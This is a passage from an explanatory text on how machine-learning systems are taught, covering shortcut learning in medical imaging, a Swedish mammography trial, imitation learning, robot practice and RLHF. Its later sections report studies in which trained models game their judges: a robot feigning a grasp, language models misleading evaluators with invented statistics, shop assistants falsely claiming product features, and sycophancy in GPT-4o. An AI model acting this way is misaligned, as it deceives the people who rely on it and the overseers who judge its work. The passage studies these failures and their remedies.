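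Shortcuts have also reached products on the market. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) used pictures of 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, to test a network that European regulators had approved for diagnosing melanoma. Violet ink, which surgeons use to mark the skin, raised the network's melanoma scores and led it to flag more harmless moles as melanomas. Heat maps suggested that the network was relying on the ink. Surgeons mark what they intend to cut out, so inked moles in the training pictures were probably cancerous more often than the rest. In October 2026, *DermArtifactDB* (2026) still listed seven kinds of stray feature in public collections of skin pictures, including ink, rulers, hair and coloured patches.

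The most direct remedy is to choose training pictures in which the suspected shortcut does not predict the label, as in the experiment with equal rates of pneumonia. When Delavari's group studied diabetic eyes, they matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and blood sugar, so that the network could not use differences in these to guess sex. This method works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

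### A trial in breast screening

Results on stored images cannot show what happens when doctors use a network on patients. The best recent evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

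In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A study compared this with screening in which AI software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists using the software had 44% less reading work and found 29% more cancers.

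The extra cancers found at screening may include some that would never have caused harm. So the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years. A missed cancer that grows will usually be found later, however the software or the radiologist classified the image.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
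| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers, and they did. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. That range includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

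The rise in the share of cancers caught is statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation. The percentages imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI support and about 260 without. Despite the roughly 80 extra cancers found at screening, only 11 fewer were found in the two years afterwards. Many of the other extra cancers might have appeared after those two years, in which case finding them early could be a real benefit, but some might never have caused harm. Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small and invasive, with no spread to the lymph nodes.

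MASAI tested radiologists working with software, so it doesn't support letting the software read mammograms alone. It also took place only in Sweden. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening, and Kristina Lång, who led the trial, expects others to follow. A clinic with different machines or patients could check whether the results carry over by counting its own interval cancers, but this would take two years.

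## Teaching by showing how it is done

Labeling a picture takes one answer, but folding a shirt takes hundreds of small movements, and each one changes what the next should be. Although few people could write all of them down, almost anyone can fold a shirt while a computer records it.

In imitation learning, a teacher does the task many times. At each moment the computer records the situation, such as the camera images and the angle of every joint, and what the teacher did next. Training then works much as it does for labelled pictures, with the situation as the picture and the action as the label. The trained model, called a policy, chooses an action for whatever situation it is in. With robots, the teacher usually operates the machine by remote control, so the recording contains only movements the robot can make.

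A teacher who demonstrates a task doesn't have to define success. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that it is often simple to show a robot how to grasp something but hard to write a scoring rule that would get it to do so.

On a short task, copying may be enough. In an experiment for *Teleopit* (2026), an operator had a humanoid robot pick up a bottle and put it in a box, and succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts. Two models were trained on recordings of those 96 successes. Without the operator, one then succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts and the other in 19 of 20. Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, though. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that even 90% success over 70 attempts is compatible with a true rate from 80.5% to 95.9%.

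### How one slip leads to another

Suppose a driving policy chooses wrongly in 1% of the situations in its recordings. Its chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This would hardly matter if each mistake affected only one step, because the policy would still get 99 steps in 100 right. But a mistake changes the situation. If the car drifts towards the edge of the road, its view is missing from the recordings because the teacher never drifted, and the policy may go wrong there far more than 1% of the time.

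In the worst case, a system trained to copy demonstrations never recovers from its first mistake. If its chance of making that mistake is ε at each step of a T-step task, it will get about εT²/2 steps wrong on average. With ε at 0.1%, that is about 5 steps in a task of 100 and about 20 in a task of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the number of wrong steps.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound of this kind:

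J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of doing the task, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and ε is how often the policy departs from the expert in situations the expert gets into. Some problems reach this rate of growth.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports the effect in a racing game where karts can fall off a track floating in space. Training on more laps by a human expert did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to get back from the edge. In a Super Mario game, the system trained to copy an expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them.

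Their remedy was DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In its simplest form it goes like this:

1. Train a policy on the teacher's recordings.
2. Let the policy do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the teacher say what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again on all of it, and repeat.

With one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. The bound also improves, to roughly J(expert) + uTε, where ε now measures departures from the expert in situations that the policy itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to J if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert could recover in a few steps, u is small and uTε grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If one wrong move ruins the task, as when a tailor cuts the cloth in the wrong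 place, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before.

It is awkward for a teacher to name the right steering angle while someone else is driving. Robot engineers therefore often have the teacher watch the robot and take over the controls when it goes wrong, leaving a recording of the correction.

### Whether the square is inevitable

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, in the worst case, a learner that can ask the expert what to do at any time does no better than one that only copies the expert's demonstrations.

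Foster and his co-authors found that copying alone often does better than the classical bound suggests. They assumed that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the learner uses one policy for every step and trains on the logarithmic error used for picture classifiers. The learner's shortfall is then at most on the order of T·ln|Π|/n, where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies it chooses among, which must include the expert's. This bound grows with T rather than T². In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with total reward kept on the same scale, the shortfall did not grow as the task got longer.

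A learner can copy a chess move exactly but can only approximate a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions, such as steering, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert moves smoothly and the system settles down by itself after a disturbance. In their proof, the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which of two systems it is controlling, and the response that steadies one destabilizes the other.

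The proof covers learners that choose each action as a smooth function of the current situation, with at most some fixed random noise. It does not cover policies that choose several actions before observing the situation again, and in simulation these copied the expert more accurately. Robot engineers were already using such policies. Another way to avoid the problem is to collect demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations.

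The 37% is the chance of a run without slips, but many tasks can still be completed after a slip. A robot that misses its grip on a sock can usually try again.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

According to *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), a policy that only imitates is at best as good as its data. The broader form of the limit argument depends on this claim, which is nearly right. However, a policy can fumble less than its teacher if the teacher's fumbles are random, for the same reason that a model trained on labels with random errors can be more accurate than those labels.

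A learner can also combine the good parts of several demonstrations. Suppose one operator gets through the first half of a job 90% of the time and the second half 50% of the time, and another operator has the reverse rates. Each finishes the job 45% of the time. A policy that copied each operator on the half they do better would finish 81% of the time, provided the first half ends in a state from which the second can start.

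It is hard to tell which parts of an attempt were good. The robotics company Physical Intelligence gives an example from making espresso in *π*0.6* (2025), its announcement of the system that Amin and colleagues built. A robot may fail to fit the coffee holder into the machine because it gripped the holder at a bad angle much earlier. The system therefore includes a second model, which estimates from the camera images how much longer the task will take. Actions that bring the end close enough get a "positive" tag, and the rest get a "negative" one. The policy trains on everything, including failed attempts, and when the robot is working, the engineers always give the policy the positive tag.

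### Robots that practise

Most of a robot's improvement beyond its demonstrator comes from practice after it has learned to imitate. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) has the fullest recent comparison. It reports success rates for the same two-armed robots at three stages of training, and for people operating them by remote control. Each single-task rate is based on 120 attempts, and the robots tested had not contributed any training data.

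| Task | Demonstrations only | With corrections | After practice | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Plugging in a charger and putting the phone away | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Putting screws into a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone and its accessories | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
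| Average | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

Packing the phone takes two to three minutes and ten steps in a fixed order. Policies trained on demonstrations alone almost never finished it, as one would expect if errors compound. With corrections, the robots were on average about as good as the operators, and they became clearly better only with practice.

During practice, operators put the objects back after each run and marked the run as a success or a failure, but nobody showed the robots anything new. When a run failed, the program took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and searched the whole fleet's successful runs for similar moments. It then trained more heavily on what the successful robots had done in those moments. For example, a robot that failed to insert the second flower learned from others that had inserted it.

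With 16 robots packing phones, the success rate was 86.7% with the search for similar moments and 64.2% without it, which was lower than before practice. The number of robots also mattered. Eight robots that each practised for the same length of time ended up worse at this task than they had started, while 96 robots reached the 98.3% in the table.

The human operators in this comparison worked by remote control, and their success at packing the phone ranged from 5 to 19 out of 20 attempts. People using their own hands would presumably do much better. The interface made a large difference in *DexDirect* (2026). With one remote-control system, people produced no usable demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard or typing on a keyboard, because they could not judge how hard the robot was touching the board and the delay made them hold keys down too long. With a system that let them guide the robot's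 arm directly, they collected 481 successful demonstrations of five tasks in the time the first system took to yield 28.

Other groups have found similar gains from practice. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), average success on four tasks rose from 43.4% after imitation to 75.1% after reinforcement learning. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues raised average success on seven tasks from 40% to 81%. When one of their robots failed, models trained partly on videos of people proposed and ranked better actions, and the robot learned from those. Amin and colleagues report success above 90% at making espresso, assembling boxes and folding T-shirts and shorts, though not at folding a more varied pile of laundry.

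Practice can also make robots faster. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a robot practised pushing an Ethernet plug into its socket for two hours, including 15 minutes of actual movement. Its median attempt then took 66 time steps, compared with 146 for the human demonstrations, and half of its attempts were faster than any demonstration.

Practice still requires a way to tell good attempts from bad, but that is easy to provide on these tasks. A plug is either in its socket or not, and an operator can see at a glance whether the box is shut.

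### Copying the goal instead of the movements

Someone who has watched a friend make tea can make it in another kitchen, where the cups are somewhere else, because they understood what the friend was trying to do. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly tries to infer the goal behind a demonstration, by looking for a score that would explain the behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a score and looks for behaviour that earns it. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) notes that a learner that has the score can work out what to do when the starting point or the surroundings change.

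Many scores explain the same behaviour. A score of zero for everything explains any behaviour, since no action is then better than another. The usual methods look for a score by which the demonstrator did nearly as well as possible, so a learner that tries to maximise it behaves much like the demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, avoided this limit by learning the score from poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best.

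Suppose three recordings show a simulated robot walking 5, 10 and 15 metres before it falls. A model trained to give the better-ranked recordings higher scores may learn to reward forward movement. Reinforcement learning on that score could then produce a robot that walks 100 metres, although nobody demonstrated such a walk. On several Atari games and simulated robot tasks, Brown and colleagues' method often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. It still worked when some of the rankings were wrong. The risk is that the model rewards something else that rises with the ranking. If the robot leaned further forward in each better-ranked recording, for example, training might exaggerate the lean.

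### Goals and mistakes

A ranking shows which attempts the teacher thinks were worse. Without one, the learner has to work out which parts of the behaviour were mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that the learner cannot do this from behaviour alone.

Suppose that Ana, playing chess with her young nephew, leaves her queen where he can take it. Several accounts of her predict this move equally well:

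| What Ana wants | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Well, except that she overlooks attacks along diagonals |
| To let her nephew win | Well |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit |

Watching more games can't by itself show what Ana wants, because for any goal, some way of choosing would lead to exactly what she does. If she loses her queen only to her nephew, most people would conclude that she is being kind, but she might instead want to win every game and play badly against children. Asking her doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and to believe it one has to assume that she knows what she wants and says so honestly.

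Armstrong and Mindermann showed that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest account, gives no good reason to reject the silly account. Let n be the length of the shortest complete description of what Ana would do in every situation. The silly account, that she wants to do exactly that and does it perfectly, is only slightly longer than n. The true account of her goals and blind spots must also produce everything she does, so it cannot be much shorter than n and may well be longer.

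People often guess each other's goals correctly, but they assume that other people are roughly like themselves. This assumption doesn't come from the behaviour they are watching, so their success is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only inference without such assumptions.

The practical question is then which assumptions are safe. Engineers often assume that people usually choose what is better for them and rarely make costly mistakes. This handles random slips, but a chess player who always overlooks diagonal attacks will seem to want to lose their queen. Another approach is to learn a person's blind spots on tasks where the goal is known, such as chess puzzles with a prize, and allow for them elsewhere. This works if the blind spots stay the same and the person wanted the prize. It might also help to look at how a person reaches a decision, since the theorem covers only what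 they do, but somebody would still have to decide which brain processes count as wanting something.

The problem hardly arises in much robot work, because an operator folding a shirt clearly wants a folded shirt. It matters more for a machine that is supposed to use people's everyday choices to learn what is good for them.

### What demonstrations carry and what they leave out

A demonstration can show what Polanyi's cyclist could not say, such as how far to lean and when to straighten up, even if the teacher is unaware of doing it. But the recording holds only what the equipment picks up. If an operator stops pushing a plug when she hears it click, a silent video shows the pushing stop for no visible reason. *KinetIQ Ascend*, from the robot company Humanoid, describes how a policy may then rely on some visible detail that happened to coincide with the action. This is the kind of shortcut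 that X-ray networks learn, and the policy can look perfect until the detail changes.

A recording shows what the teacher did, but not what else would have been acceptable. If an operator always puts the manual into the box before the charger, the robot can't tell whether the order matters, though one sentence of instruction would settle it. Instructions can also help a robot combine skills it already has. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a robot that failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer on its own, but succeeded when a person gave it step-by-step instructions.

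Showing and telling both require a teacher who knows how the task should go. For a task like the simulated robot's backflip, people can only judge the attempts.

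## Teaching by picking the better of two attempts

Anyone can watch a simulated robot attempt a backflip twice and say which attempt looks more like a backflip. Engineers can train a machine on such choices alone, and they now train chatbots in much the same way.

### Why judging asks less of a teacher

A teacher needs words to explain a skill, and needs the skill itself to demonstrate it. Someone can pick the better of two results without having either. For example, an editor may prefer one story to another because of a rhythm she can't name, but her choice still records the preference.

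In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) argued that evaluating something is generally easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers choose between smartphones they couldn't build. If people could not judge skills they lack, he said, there would be no professional athletes, because nobody would know who was good.

Judging a result is sometimes harder than producing it. It is easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is yours. Leike also expected training on human judgement to start failing once AI systems took on work that people cannot evaluate reliably, such as writing a large program that might contain subtle bugs.

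### A backflip from 900 choices

The experiment that made the method practical for modern neural networks was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games without giving them any score to aim for. The training repeats four steps:

1. The robot tries things, at first at random, and the program records its movements.
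2. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call the clips equal or say that they can't compare them.
3. The program trains a reward model, a network that predicts which clip people would prefer and gives each moment a score.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the robot to earn high scores from the reward model.

The robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it practised for about 70 simulated hours in the meantime. The person saw at most one of those hours, since 900 pairs of two-second clips last an hour. The reward model scored the rest, which someone would otherwise have had to watch.

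By Turing's argument, 900 choices between two clips can carry no more than 900 bits. That was enough because the simulator determined which joint movements would lift and turn the robot, so the person only had to indicate which results looked right. An OpenAI team also spent two hours writing a scoring formula for backflips by hand, but the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), another team trained a robot to do double backflips, a harder trick, with only 300 comparisons. Its reward model took the sequence of movements into account, because a model that scores each moment separately cannot count rotations.

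Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. A judge who scores clumsy backflips out of ten has to decide what a five looks like and apply that standard consistently to hundreds of clips.

People also have to keep making comparisons during training. When the researchers collected them all at the start, a program learning the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. The early clips showed only a beginner's play, so the reward model had little basis for scoring later play. Ross and colleagues' racing karts had a similar problem, since nobody had recorded how to get back from the edge of the track.

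The researchers also tested the method on tasks that had a true score, which they hid from the learner, to see how much worse it did than training on that score. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as the true score. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the programs improved at most of them, but the Qbert program never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

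### Turning choices into scores

Judges disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves, so a reward model predicts how likely a person is to choose each option. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two attempts, the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two attempts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring attempt's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change these chances. The rating system used in chess also predicts who will win from the difference between two players' ratings.

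The formula lets the reward model compare attempts that nobody has compared. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, A scores 2 points higher than C, and the model predicts that people would choose A over C 88% of the time.

Training a reward model works much like training a picture classifier. Suppose the model scores clip A one point above clip B, but the judge picks B. The model gave that choice a probability of 27%, so the error is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together. Had the judge picked A, the error would have been only 0.31. One careless choice among hundreds does little harm. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

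Chatbot developers use the same formula on pairs of written answers and call the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they rely on preferences because nobody can write down precisely what makes an answer good. A reward model for text, much like the full model that Spangher and colleagues trained on readers' votes, can learn preferences that written criteria miss, but it can also learn shortcuts.

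Learning from choices also lets a model do better than the examples people write for it to copy. OpenAI found that a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on comparisons summarised text better than one with 12 billion trained only on examples. Judges also preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset.

### The limit set by the judge's eye

The method trains a system to produce what the judge prefers, which can differ from what the teacher wanted. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the judges see depth.

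Judging written answers led to similar surprises. For *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI asked judges only to check that summaries were accurate. The judges preferred sentences copied whole from the original, so the model learned to copy. In the later work on summaries, judges tended to prefer longer ones, and the model ended up writing to the maximum length allowed.

Suppose that confident wording adds 1.5 points to how good an answer seems, and being correct adds 1.0. A wrong answer with confident wording then seems better than a correct answer without it, if the two are otherwise equal.

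| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Hesitant | 1.0 | 0 |

A confident wrong answer scores 0.5 points higher than a hesitant correct one. By the formula, people will prefer the wrong answer 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 62% of the time.

Training then exaggerates this preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result about the best a model can do if it is rewarded for high scores but penalised for drifting from its original behaviour. The chance of each answer is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its score and β is how hard the training pushes, and the chances are then rescaled to add up to 1. If a model starts out giving the confident wrong answer and the hesitant correct one equally often, the share of confident wrong answers grows like this:

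| Training pressure (β) | Confident wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 10 | 99% |

On questions the model can answer, this training still favours the truth, because an answer that is both confident and correct earns the most, 2.5 points. On questions it can't answer, the model can't reliably earn the point for being correct, but it can always earn the 1.5 for sounding sure.

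As with the labellers who all called huskies wolves, adding judges who share the weakness won't help.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens with real judges. They used two tasks in which they knew the right answer but the judges had to work it out. In one, a language model answered a question about a long text by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a puzzle.

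For the reading task, they trained the model with two reward models, one fitted to people's earlier judgements of similar arguments and the other to choices made on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their judges, who in a trial run had mostly checked programs with a few easy tests of their own.

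Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to questions, with three minutes for each, and 10 students who knew Python judged programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The table shows how much more often they approved the model's answers after training, and how often they accepted wrong ones.

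| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the model's answers were correct. The judges put in no less effort afterward, and when judging programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

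The judges' notes help explain the change. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong options often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were consistent, and some contained invented statistics that one judge cited as a reason for agreeing. Faulty programs became harder to read, so judges relied on their own tests, and some of the programs passed them all. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on the true answers instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

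Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* after examining the code for the reading task. They found that the reward model never received the text that the question was about. The model being trained received only the beginning, which in more than 85% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the obvious way to raise its score was to make its answers sound convincing.

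Chandna and colleagues repeated the version that used Chatbot Arena choices, but gave both models the whole text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where guessing gives 50%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they cut the texts short again, the model learned little but still did not show the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy.

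The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the text from the reward model, because people in a hurry can't check a long article either. They added that cutting texts short is common in training.

The criticism is a good reason not to take the figures in the table as typical of chatbot training. It does not invalidate the finding about the judges, who had the full text and still accepted more of the wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the judging or rerun the programming experiment, though they noted that the puzzle descriptions had also been cut short in about a third of cases. The experiment is best read as showing what happens when a model cannot do a task and its score depends on appearing to have done it.

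### Models trained for satisfaction

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to advise customers in a simulated shop. The models could see a table of each product's features, sometimes with gaps, but the customers could not. A larger language model played the customers and picked the better of two conversations as soon as they ended. As training went on, the customers' ratings rose, but the value they got from their purchases fell.

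In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang and his colleagues took the cheapest product for each customer and varied what the trained assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted.

| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It did not have the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

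The researchers also estimated the models' beliefs by asking multiple-choice questions and measuring the probabilities of the answers. These estimates changed much less than the sales talk. The training seems to have weakened the link between what the model had learned about a product and its claims to the customer.

Both of these experiments show what training on quick approval can do, but a language model supplied the feedback, so they don't show how easily real customers would have approved. A commercial case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had begun to flatter them and agree with almost anything, a fault known as sycophancy, and the company withdrew the update.

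OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. It concluded that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal (Willison, 2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some people who tried the model before its release thought it seemed slightly "off". But OpenAI launched it because users in a trial had rated it well. The trial relied partly on the same kind of rating as the training, so it was unlikely to reveal what was wrong with that rating.

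Sycophancy can arise without a mistake of this sort. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user stated a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the corrections. When the researchers generated several answers per question and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

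They also worked out which features of the judges' choices lead to this. A reward model may not favour agreement even if judges usually do. Suppose that in three pairs out of four, judges prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which gives it a lead of about 0.4 points in the reward model's scores. In the fourth pair, the agreeing answer is outrageous flattery, and judges choose the correction 95% of the time, which gives the correction a lead of about 2.9 points. The agreeing answers' average lead is then (3 × 0.4 − 2.9) / 4 ≈ −0.4 points, so light training favours corrections. Stronger training depends mostly on the few highest-scoring answers, so one very persuasive piece of flattery can reverse the result.

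### Whether the remedies help

Liang and colleagues tried having a simulated customer choose between the two conversations only after buying something and learning whether it met the need. An assistant can persuade a customer to expect a good result, but it can't change whether the television has the feature.

They tested assistants trained in each way on 200 people, who shopped in ten made-up situations.

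| | Trained on immediate choices | Trained on choices made afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning how the purchase turned out | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

The remedy clearly worked in this shop. Customers' immediate ratings could not have shown the difference, because they were almost equal for both assistants. The assistants trained on later choices also did somewhat better than the original model on general tests of truthfulness and sycophancy, though the gain on sycophancy was small.

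The method depends on simulating outcomes well, which is easier for advice about buying a television than for advice about a career or an illness. OpenAI moved in a similar direction after withdrawing its update, promising in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Another remedy is to subtract points for agreeing with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. For example, if agreeing answers always score 0.5 points higher than the others, the penalty is 0.5, and the model agrees as often as it did before training. They tested their account of how sycophancy grows, but did not train a model with the penalty. They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program picked the highest-scoring of several answers.

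The penalty also requires someone to know which of the user's beliefs are false, since a model shouldn't lose points for agreeing with a true one. This is easy for trivia questions with known answers, but if the judges are wrong about a disputed question, the penalty would penalize correct answers. The program that detects agreement will also make mistakes, and the model may learn to exploit them.

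Changing who judges the answers may help. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy grows fastest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up button, because people with a mistaken belief will like hearing it confirmed. They have not tested this, but developers could have strangers rate the same answers and compare the reward models trained on each set of ratings.

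Anyone training on people's choices can also repeat Wen and colleagues' measurement. They can choose questions with known answers, hide those answers from the judges, and count how many wrong responses the judges approve before and after training. If approval rises while accuracy stays the same, the judges need more time, more information or help from an AI system. If a program can check the answers, engineers may not need the judges.

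## Teaching by checking results

A Sudoku grid may take an hour to fill in, but a computer can check a finished one almost instantly by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once. For tasks like this, engineers can train a model using a verifier, an automatic procedure that checks whether a result is correct. Common verifiers are test suites, which run a program on inputs with known answers, and proof checkers, which check each step of a mathematical proof.

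The model makes many attempts at a problem, and the verifier's marks are the reward in reinforcement learning. Nobody has to explain the task, demonstrate it or look at the attempts.

Reinforcement works only if some attempts pass. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance that 100 attempts include at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is about 1%. In that case all 100 attempts nearly always fail, and the model learns nothing from them because they all get the same mark.

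### Specifying and verifying

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI, wrote in *Verifiability* (2025) that hand-written software easily automates what people can specify, while learned software easily automates what they can verify. The jobs most open to automation have therefore changed since the 1980s, from what Autor called routine work to work that a machine can practise.

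Karpathy set three conditions for practice. The setting must be resettable, so the machine can start again after a failure; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning some automatic process can score each attempt. Chess meets all three conditions, while a company merger meets none, because nobody can undo it and try again, a company attempts very few, and no program can determine whether one was wise.

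The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), made a similar claim and called it verifier's law. It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei listed five properties that make a task easy to train on:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
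2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: the verifier can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict closely tracks how good the solution really is.
5. Continuous reward: the verifier can rank many solutions to one problem, not just pass or fail them.

The last property matters most when a problem is too hard to solve by luck. Anyone can check a guess at the key to a well-designed cipher, but a key with one wrong digit fails as completely as any other wrong key, so a learner cannot tell when it is getting close. By contrast, Google's AlphaEvolve system could measure its progress when it searched for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. Every arrangement has a size, so the system could keep the smaller ones and vary them. It also didn't have to learn anything that carries over to other problems, because its users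 only wanted a good answer to this one.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed, and nearly all of them are easy to verify. He adds that a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular, which weakens the evidence by leaving few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. The words "possible to solve" also make the law difficult to refute, since a defender can always call an unsolved task impossible. The law works better as a rule of thumb, though its forecast has held up very well in mathematics.

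### Skills that nobody could have demonstrated

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from its rules alone, by playing against itself like the chess program that Collins described. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That version had begun by learning from human games. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human experts' moves. That network predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

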